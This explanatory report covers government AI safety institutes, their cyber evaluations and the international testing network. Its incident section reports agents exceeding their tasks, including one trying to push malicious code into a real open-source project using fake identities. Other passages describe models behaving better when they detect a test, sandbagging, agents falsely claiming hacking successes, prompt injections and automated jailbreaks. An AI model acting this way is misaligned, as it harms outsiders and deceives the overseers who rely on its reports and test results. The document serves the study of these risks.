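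In December they published a second report, on OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that worked through problems at length before answering. The American testers gave both models the same 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%), one fewer than the best model they compared it with, and o1 solved 18 (45%). With only 40 challenges, some of that difference could be luck. Models have since improved at hacking. By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could solve all six of the British institute's longest tasks every time, even with the token limit.

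### How fast hacking ability is growing

UK AISI measures models' progress in hacking by the length of the tasks they can complete. For each task in its main test set, it estimates how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

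In a May 2026 post, the institute reported that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated eight months. The new estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. Results from METR, an American nonprofit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

With the doubling time rounded up to five months, the length of task that models can reliably complete doubles 18 ÷ 5 = 3.6 times in 18 months. Starting from one hour, it would grow to about 12 hours, since 2^3.6 is about 12. With the older estimate of eight months, it would reach just under five hours, so a three-month difference in the estimate greatly changes what a government should prepare for.

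The trend may already be out of date. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above it, but the institute couldn't measure how far above because its longest task takes only 12 hours. The institute also couldn't tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Its cyber ranges are harder. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks have no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to them, so the results don't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

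Models that anyone can download are also catching up. The AI Security Institute found that the best of them trailed the leading closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and by 4 to 7 months in its July 2026 study. Governments therefore have less time to prepare between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it spreads to models that no company can withdraw.

The evidence on safeguards is more mixed. Testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried, according to Computer Weekly's account of the institute's December 2025 trends report. But finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that works against a model's safety rules in general, took minutes with older models and several hours with newer ones. Two months later the institute published an automated way to find such jailbreaks, even in the best-defended systems, so this progress may not last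 long once attackers can automate the search.

In October 2026 the institute published test results on downloadable models that work with proteins. Removing dangerous material from the training data made the models safer, but further training could undo the protection, and anyone who downloads a model can train it further.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, agents in one of the British institute's cyber tests began acting against real people. The testers were comparing two cyber ranges and had run seven models through them a total of 122 times. They had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see what a capable attacker could do. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond its task. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

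In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities it had created to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm, but it admitted that human vigilance had narrowly prevented the worst outcome in several cases.

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is higher than the overall rate of 10 out of 122 runs.

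The agents' activity started on July 25, but nobody was watching the test live, and the institute noticed it only on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It then stopped all the runs within an hour.

The institute accepted part of the blame. It had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means. The testers also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they thought the models' training had made this unnecessary.

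These mistakes don't fully explain what happened, since in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, agreed that better instructions might have prevented this incident but said that no wording could prevent every misunderstanding.

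Anthropic described four similar incidents at another evaluation partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and then connected it to the internet by mistake.

The British institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, and ministers informed Parliament in a written statement on September 7. By October 1 the institute had made three changes and could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened its controls on internet access, which testers now have to justify and no longer get by default. It introduced live monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions. It also reviewed how it designs its tests and added extra checks that an agent can solve each task in the intended way. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, helped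 with the work.

The institute also investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in a simulation. The model often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated too, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, which makes it hard to dismiss the incident as a simple misunderstanding. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less strongly.

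In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, as Ticong reports. Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models do better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The reason could be better training, or the models could be detecting that they are in a test. But in September the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

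### What a test cannot show

A successful test establishes a lower bound on a model's abilities, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). Predicting how those abilities will carry over to other situations is harder. If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, testers can predict how it will do on similar questions, but they can't be sure how well it would attack a real network.

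A result also applies only to the version tested. The institute had already published its findings on Mythos Preview when it received the newer version, which did better. A company can keep improving a model after the tests end, so an evaluation before release may understate the abilities of the product customers eventually use.

Tests of behavior can also mislead because a model may act differently when it recognizes a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described a quick experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempted the model to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a test of agents' behavior. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57%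 to 53%. An effect as large as the one in Fable 5.2 could make a dishonest model look honest, though peralice calls the work very tentative.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they are aware of being tested. It judged that this awareness had shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of the test transcripts it examined, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these figures, criticizes the company for offering little evidence of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, which readers need in order to tell how far to discount the good results.

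One response is to make tests more realistic. The AI Security Institute built a tool that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company, and used it to check whether models would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage in the four models it tested. But disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, or closed testing environments, had worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite efforts to hide such clues.

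A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model can hide an ability this way, even a careful test could give a government false confidence. The institute tried ten ways of detecting sandbagging in 2025.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. Good behavior is weaker evidence if the model has detected that it is in a test, because it may behave worse elsewhere.

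Testing just before release can also come too late, because a company can use a new model in its own research before the public gets it. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear during development. The institute wants to work with companies on better practices for this stage, but it isn't asking for the power to impose them.

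## Institutes built out of existing research bodies, 2024 to 2026

Britain recruited a new team for its AI safety institute, and the United States set up its institute within its standards agency. Most countries that followed at first staffed theirs with people who already worked for the state or for publicly funded laboratories. This saved time, but they also had existing employers and other duties.

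Governments mostly either formed a federation of existing bodies or had one organization host the institute. The host adds the institute as a new unit or takes on the title itself, and it employs the staff. Hosting isn't really consolidation, because unlike a federation it doesn't bring separate bodies together.

| Country | Launch | Form | Host or steering body | Who does the technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
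| Japan | February 2024 | Hosting | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | IPA staff, with help from other state research institutes |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Hosting | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | The center's researchers |
| Canada | November 2024 | Hosting, with research done elsewhere | The innovation ministry | The National Research Council, and academics funded through CIFAR |
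| South Korea | November 2024 | Hosting | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | The institute's own researchers, with a consortium of companies and universities |
| India | January 2025 | Federation | The IndiaAI Mission, a government program | Universities and other partner institutions |
| France | January 2025 | Federation | Two government bodies, jointly | Four existing public bodies |
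| China | February 2025 | Loose federation | No single host | Member universities, laboratories and state research institutes |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Hosting | The industry department | A team in the department |

When these eight governments wanted several research bodies to work together, they federated them or, in Canada's case, funded their research. None of the eight founded its institute through a merger.

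A merger makes most sense when the bodies do similar work, as Ofcom's predecessors did. The French bodies have little in common apart from some expertise in AI. Merging them would have meant dissolving the national measurement laboratory and the agency that defends the government's computer networks. Moving only their AI testers into a new agency would have taken away people each body needed for its other work.

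### France: four bodies under one name

Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, launched the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on January 31, 2025, ten days before an international AI summit in Paris. She said it would help people "use AI in confidence", InDiplomacy reported. In his foreword to *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a government document from that February, the prime minister also presented the institute as a way to build trust. Like the British in 2023, the French government wanted safety work to encourage people to use AI.

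The institute has four members. France brought them together "without creating a new legal structure", according to Campus France, the agency that promotes French universities abroad. Each contributes something different:

- **ANSSI**, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers break into computer systems.
- **Inria**, the national computer science institute, contributes researchers. In September 2026 it launched its own €13.5 million research program on evaluating AI, which LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) describes.
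- **LNE**, the national measurement and testing laboratory, had been measuring AI performance for more than 15 years by the time INESIA opened. LNE (2025) counts more than 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics.
- **PEReN** is a small government team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms.

A government might start with existing bodies because a new agency would need years to match LNE's 1,500 evaluations. But most of LNE's experience comes from systems much narrower than a frontier model. A laboratory that is good at measuring how well software recognizes images still has to learn how to test whether an agent can break into a network.

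The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) direct INESIA. The SGDSN, headed by Nicolas Roche in late 2026, works for the prime minister, and the DGE is the part of the economy ministry that supports business. They have more control over some of INESIA's members than others. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN and PEReN is attached to the DGE, while Inria and LNE are public establishments with their own boards.

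INESIA isn't a legal entity, so it can't hire anyone and couldn't sign an access agreement with a company such as OpenAI. Its researchers and engineers remain employees of its four members, and a member or the state would have to sign any access agreement for it.

### What INESIA produced in its first two years

The four members could work together immediately because they were already doing so. A week after the launch, ANSSI presented a paper on the cyber risks facing AI systems. The other three members co-signed it, as did the data protection regulator, the defense ministry's AI agency and 19 international partners, none of which belonged to INESIA. Work on the paper must have started well before INESIA existed, so it is better evidence of the members' existing cooperation than of the federation's effect.

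Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported that INESIA published its first results on December 7, 2026. That was 22 months after its launch. The British institute published its first test results in May 2024, about six months after it was founded, though it didn't name the models. One case can't prove that federating caused the French delay, but it suggests that having experts isn't enough to publish results quickly. Someone also has to make the work their priority, and INESIA's experts all have employers with other priorities.

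ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes work in four areas. Researchers in two of them, cybersecurity and AI agents, measure how much a model could help someone attack a computer system. Those in a third measure how much sensitive knowledge about biology and chemistry models share. Researchers in the fourth, information manipulation, examine the positions models take on narratives in public debate. Choosing which narratives to test is delicate for an institute steered partly from the prime minister's office.

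The main publication was a technical report on AI in cybersecurity. The tests covered flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and a replica of a road tunnel, where AI models took control of the fans. Boero (2026), in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, describes both impressive performances and stumbles. The models also reported successes they hadn't achieved, so an evaluator who relies on an agent's own account of an attack will overestimate its ability.

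ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published the report under their own names. The same day, according to *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026), they and the data protection regulator released PANAME, a free tool for checking whether a model has memorized personal data. French public bodies can evidently do useful joint work on AI with or without INESIA, so it is hard to tell how much the institute adds. Its main contribution may be to give ministers and foreign governments a single point of contact.

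The arrangement also leaves no single person clearly responsible if INESIA misses a dangerous ability. The prime minister answers for the SGDSN and the economy minister for the DGE, while Inria and LNE have their own heads. In Britain, Parliament could question the one minister responsible for the institute.

INESIA's authority is just as limited. In April 2026 it was still a coordinating body with no statutory role, according to Glacis (2026), a company that sells compliance services. A bill to name the French authorities responsible for the EU's AI Act was still before Parliament. INESIA does technical work to support the Act's application, but other bodies have the power to enforce it.

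For 2027, INESIA plans to improve its testing methods, develop French expertise in attacking AI models, follow the diagnosis of incidents, and work more closely with French evaluators and foreign institutes. The plans ANSSI lists don't include giving the institute a separate legal status.

### Looser federations in India and China

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an institute on January 30, 2025, the day before INESIA's launch. He described a "hub and spoke" design, in which a central office coordinates research at universities and other institutions. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government program that also pays for computing power and Indian AI models.

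The program had already chosen research projects on topics such as reducing bias and making a trained model forget specific data, which gave the institute a head start. The design also lets India draw on many universities without moving anyone. But a network of academic projects is better suited to developing tools than to examining a new model in the two weeks before its release. The hub would need its own testers or a standing agreement with one of the spokes to do that.

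China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is an even looser coalition whose members each continue their own work. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. One of its main purposes is to represent Chinese AI safety research abroad.

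The coalition's members have plenty of expertise. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, along with tests of several models. It did not do this on the coalition's behalf, so the work is evidence of one member's abilities but little evidence of the coalition's. The laboratory also develops its own models, which makes it a less independent judge of AI risk than a government testing team would be.

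A foreign official who shares a test method with CnAISDA can't be sure whether the recipient is the Chinese state or a group of researchers the state tolerates. The coalition can't commit the government to anything, and it has no authority over Chinese AI companies.

### Hosting in Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Singapore took the fastest route in May 2024, when the government named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute. The centre had existed since 2022 and already had a director, researchers and offices.

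An institute hosted by a university can recruit academics and publish more easily, but it is less suited to tests that need secret knowledge about weapons. Singapore has put more effort into testing how models behave in Asian languages and cultures, which British and American testers were likely to overlook. In late 2024 its digital agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran a red-teaming exercise with participants from nine Asian countries. The agency's partner was Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, who had briefly been a research director at the British taskforce.

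The agency published the results in February 2025. As in France, much of the relevant work does not appear under the institute's own name.

Japan set up its institute as a new unit in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), an agency under the economy ministry that handles cybersecurity and runs national exams for IT professionals. The institute's first executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan. The design has some features of a federation, since a council of ministries coordinates policy and state research institutes such as RIKEN contribute expertise, but the institute sits within a single agency under one director.

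In September 2024, seven months after its launch, the Japanese institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety and another to red-teaming. The evaluation guide lists ten things to check, including harmful output, privacy and robustness. The institute started much faster than INESIA, though writing a guide is easier than testing a frontier model. Publishing guides also fits the Japanese plan to rely on partners for evaluations. A company can use the guides to check its own product, but the Japanese government can't learn from them what a particular new model can do.

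South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a government-funded laboratory known for its work on telecommunications. Kim Myung-joo, a professor at Seoul Women's University, became its first director. He presented the institute as a partner for companies rather than a regulator. It started with a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies.

ETRI brings engineers and long experience working with Korean industry to the institute it hosts. It also develops AI, so it has an interest in the success of the technology the institute tests. A separate director and published methods can reduce this conflict, but ETRI still employs the testers.

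Unlike INESIA, the Korean institute has the advantage of a basis in law. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, expressly allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute but does not require it.

### Canada: a ministry that funds research elsewhere

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, is a small office in the innovation ministry that shares its work with outside researchers. The National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, leads projects that officials request. CIFAR, a nonprofit that has coordinated Canada's national AI research strategy since 2017, funds projects that academics propose.

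This division addresses a weakness of research funding. Academics may have better ideas than officials about what to study, but they have no obligation to answer a minister's urgent question, so it helps that the research council can. CIFAR's funding gives the institute access to Canada's strong university groups without requiring researchers to become civil servants. One of the early CIFAR projects is about AI-generated evidence in courts, a subject that an institute focused on weapons and hacking would probably not have studied.

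The disadvantage is that Canada's best experts don't work for its institute. If a company offered ten days of access to an unreleased model, the office would first have to find people who were free and had permission to see it, while a permanent testing team could start the same afternoon.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia announced its institute in November 2025, two years after Britain, and put it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government wanted it to test new systems, advise ministers and help existing regulators deal with risks from AI, but gave it no powers over companies. Because the department is an ordinary part of government, the responsible minister can direct the institute and has to answer for it. This makes the arrangement clearer than the French one.

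In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The delay exposed a weakness that a clear chain of command couldn't fix. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

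An AI safety institute can help investigate such a breach, and its tests might show beforehand that agents are capable of one. But it has nothing to investigate if neither the company nor the affected agency reports the breach. Putting the institute in a research laboratory, or federating it with the country's cybersecurity agency, might have improved its expertise but would not have obliged OpenAI to tell the government in June.

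## The international network of institutes, 2024 to 2026

Ten of these bodies also work together in an international network, which has no power over them or over companies. It grew out of an AI summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, where ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, records the leaders' "shared ambition to develop an international network". It lists steps they might take but did not promise to, such as exchanging tests, monitoring incidents and sharing information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate".

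That left the practical questions open. Before the first meeting, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged members to settle the network's objectives, deliverables and timelines.

### The San Francisco meeting

The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership hasn't changed since. Germany and Italy had backed the Seoul statement but didn't get seats of their own, while Kenya joined although it hadn't backed the statement. The EU is represented by its AI Office, which is a regulator.

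Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told participants that "we can't release models that are going to endanger people", TIME reported, but the network had no way to stop such releases. Its members agreed on four areas of work: safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting test results, and including more countries. They also agreed that risk assessments should meet six conditions, such as being reproducible and leading to action.

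The United States became the first chair. *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, NIST's fact sheet for the meeting, left the details of governance, structure and meeting schedule for members to discuss there. Members have worked by consensus, publishing what they all accept and listing the rest as open questions. Each institute answers to its own government, so the chair can organize meetings and circulate drafts but can't give other institutes orders.

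Governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including ways to detect it. USAID, the American foreign aid agency, was to make the largest first-year contribution, $3.8 million. The Trump administration dismantled USAID within months, which put that contribution in doubt.

### Three joint tests

The network's most concrete work has been a series of joint tests, which members ran more to improve their methods than to learn how any particular model scored. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025. Members published the third in July 2025.

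| Exercise | Participants | What the models had to do | Languages besides English |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Answer academic questions, stick to the facts in a given text, work in several languages | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba |
| February 2025 | Every member except the United States | Respond safely in conversation | Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu |
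| July 2025 | Every member except the United States | Use software tools without committing fraud or leaking private data; carry out hacking tasks | Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |

The three institutes in the first exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, so they didn't need special access. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, as could the techniques used to optimize a model. Optimizing usually means making a model cheaper or faster to run, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, so two laboratories that download the same model may test slightly different versions. This matters for any government that wants to rely on another's tests. If a British score is higher than a Singaporean one, the model Britain tested may be more capable, or Britain may just have set up the test differently.

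In the second exercise, members tested how well safeguards worked in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) also covers the quality of the models' refusals and how well an AI model could judge the answers. The highest pass rates were about 99%. Models did worst against prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack a model.

The third exercise was much harder because the models worked as agents. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the other, on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

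Singapore's strand tested each of two unnamed models on 156 tasks per language, using simulated tools. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third type, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, for example by posting a list of tweets without noticing that one contained a password.

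The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. Harmful actions account for only some of the failures, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, in some tasks, if it couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The pass rate therefore doesn't distinguish dangerous agents from incompetent ones, and it could rise as models improve even if they became no more cautious.

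### How the set-up changed the scores

The third exercise gives a better idea of which details of a test matter, and grading mattered a great deal. Two AI models judged the agents' behavior, and human annotators checked their verdicts. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. A 36% disagreement rate is about 56 of the 156 tasks, while the gap between the larger agent's best and worst languages was only about 37 tasks. Some disagreements cancel out, but an institute that relied on an AI judge alone could easily mistake a grading problem for a difference between languages.

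The judges were usually too lenient. They sometimes passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, although the humans counted this as partial compliance. In Mandarin, though, both judges were stricter than the humans.

Translation caused problems too. Participants had to translate about 1,000 software tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working, and the agent might fail for a reason unrelated to safety. The report also includes separate analyses of changes to the prompts and of bugs in the virtual machines used for the hacking tests.

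Other settings mattered less. The South Korean team varied the larger model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It ran each setting five times and found no significant difference in safety. It also found that larger models were generally safer, with one exception in the fraud tasks that it couldn't explain. In the main exercise, each model was run only once in each language, and Seah and colleagues caution that a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

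### Who ran the tests

Some members took part in a joint testing exercise without running any of the tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the published records of all three exercises to classify what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests in the third. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

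Kenya's role grew from annotating answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new fraud tasks and accompanying tools, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, and Kenya, the member best able to spot mistakes in Kiswahili, had little control over the scoring.

Adan and colleagues take this as a sign that joint testing can include a country without enabling it to test models on its own. They found no record of Canada running a model either, so the problem isn't just that poorer countries lack money. They also acknowledge that reports may leave out some of what participants did, and that Canada or Kenya may have preferred a smaller role. Dividing up the work is a sensible way to finish a joint test, but it is less helpful if the network is supposed to leave each member with a working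 testing team.

### What the new name left out

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

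The new name also drops "institutes", which arguably makes it more accurate, since the EU's AI Office was never an institute. The loss of "safety" reflects a narrower program. In 2024 the members wanted a common understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them. After San Diego they concentrated on how to measure what models can do.

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, sets out eight principles of good testing that the network's members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, and report how uncertain their results are. Members left open whether a test should start from a theory of how a model's abilities could lead to real harm, which is how the British institute plans its own misuse tests. Without agreement on this, the network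 can still improve the quality of tests, but its members will have trouble agreeing on which results should worry a government.

### The network in 2026 and the American role

The members planned to meet again at the AI summit in India in February 2026. In July they gathered in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to best practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, is for outside evaluators who want to run existing tests and mark them automatically.

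The guide addresses the problem from the first joint test. It recommends that evaluators use the same scoring rules and graders for every model they compare. Prompts and settings can differ between models if the aim is to measure the most each can do. The guide also recommends that evaluators record each change and check a sample of automatic scores against human judgments.

These instructions are useful, but they cover the easiest part of the subject. The guide leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Much of the evidence governments care about most comes from those tests and studies. The members reasoned that new evaluators would probably begin with automated tests, and they plan to work on agents next. By November 2026, Adan and colleagues still had only three published joint exercises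 to examine, and the latest was more than a year old.

The United States still belongs to the network and helps shape its guidance, although it is not listed as a participant in the last two joint tests. American representatives attended the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the Australian government, and the US center hosted the San Diego meeting five months later. The 2026 guide builds on a NIST draft, so American officials have influenced the text considerably. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its account of the Seoul meeting, lists the United States as a member but doesn't specify which countries attended.

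American officials have been frank about their reasons for staying in the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the center took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Most governments join international bodies partly to advance their own interests, but the statement suggests that the Americans value this network as a way to spread their testing methods. The renaming probably made it easier for them to stay.

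### What members can share

Members can freely exchange test methods, software and results on models that anyone can download. Sharing results on unreleased models is harder, because a company can end an institute's access if it thinks its secrets are leaking. Outsiders rarely see the terms of access, but an institute that passed a confidential result to nine foreign governments without asking the company would seriously risk losing future access.

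The network's members have done their closest sharing outside it. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to share access to models, and later that year they jointly tested unreleased ones. By contrast, the network's first exercise used a public model, and its third report omitted the models' names.

Secrecy about weapons also limits what the institutes can share. On the day the network first met, the US government announced a national taskforce to test models for dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons. It included the US institute, the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Security Agency, but no foreign members. Testers who rely on classified knowledge may be unable to show their questions to foreign partners, who can learn little from the scores without seeing the questions.

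Publishing every detail of a test can be dangerous even when none of it is classified. In 2026, the Canadian institute proposed that evaluators be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold hacking and weapons datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Withholding the datasets also keeps test questions out of training data, where they would inflate future scores. However, it prevents other institutes from fully repeating the most sensitive tests, even though repeatability is one of the network's principles.

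### Britain's offer and the Manchester Compact

Britain has sought a larger role than coordinating a scientific network. In April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the AI Security Institute after its tests of Claude Mythos. She planned to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker and said he would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to pursue a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

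Burnham gave more detail on November 30, the day he asked the institute to publish its letter warning him about the growing risks. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
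- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks would change the most, because governments could turn them into specific duties. For instance, a country could require developers to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, which might have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. The guardrail on control is harder to write into a rule, because nobody can reliably prove that a very capable model will do what people want.

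Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This could help governments without their own testers, and it would go further than the network, which mainly teaches members how to test. But his office did not say who could use the service, who would pay for it, or whether companies would let Britain share findings about unreleased models. Countries that relied on British tests would also lose their early warning whenever Britain lost access to models, as it did in September when the White House had American models withheld from the institute.

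The institute was also to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December 2026. By early December, there were no news reports that it had. Burnham hopes for agreement on the compact during 2027, but the leaders' summit isn't until that November, and he acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

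The American position is a serious obstacle. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reports that a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Curi's *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead while it was divided over AI policy. The compact might get around the objection to new bodies, because existing institutes could carry out the checks, but it would still ask American companies to accept outside scrutiny. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and the tight timetable as further difficulties for Burnham.

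### Science without China or binding duties

There is a good case for the network as a forum for scientific cooperation. It costs little, and its joint tests exposed errors that a single institute working in English would probably have missed. Shared methods also help countries that will never have a large testing team. Because members stuck to technical questions, the network survived a change of US administration that might have ended a more ambitious organization.

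The network's influence on companies and governments is much harder to find. No member has to test a model, share a warning or act on one. Britain and the United States were both members when the White House had models withheld from the British, and membership gave Britain no right to object. Binding duties might have helped, but the United States would probably have refused them. Without the United States, which has most of the leading developers, the network would have had even less to share.

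China's absence matters more for agreements than for testing. Members can already test Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese researchers can read the network's guides. But members can't settle rules for Chinese developers without China, and they are unlikely to invite CnAISDA, China's loose counterpart to an institute, because the United States wants to "counter authoritarian influence". Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests the two countries were moving further apart even before Burnham's proposal.

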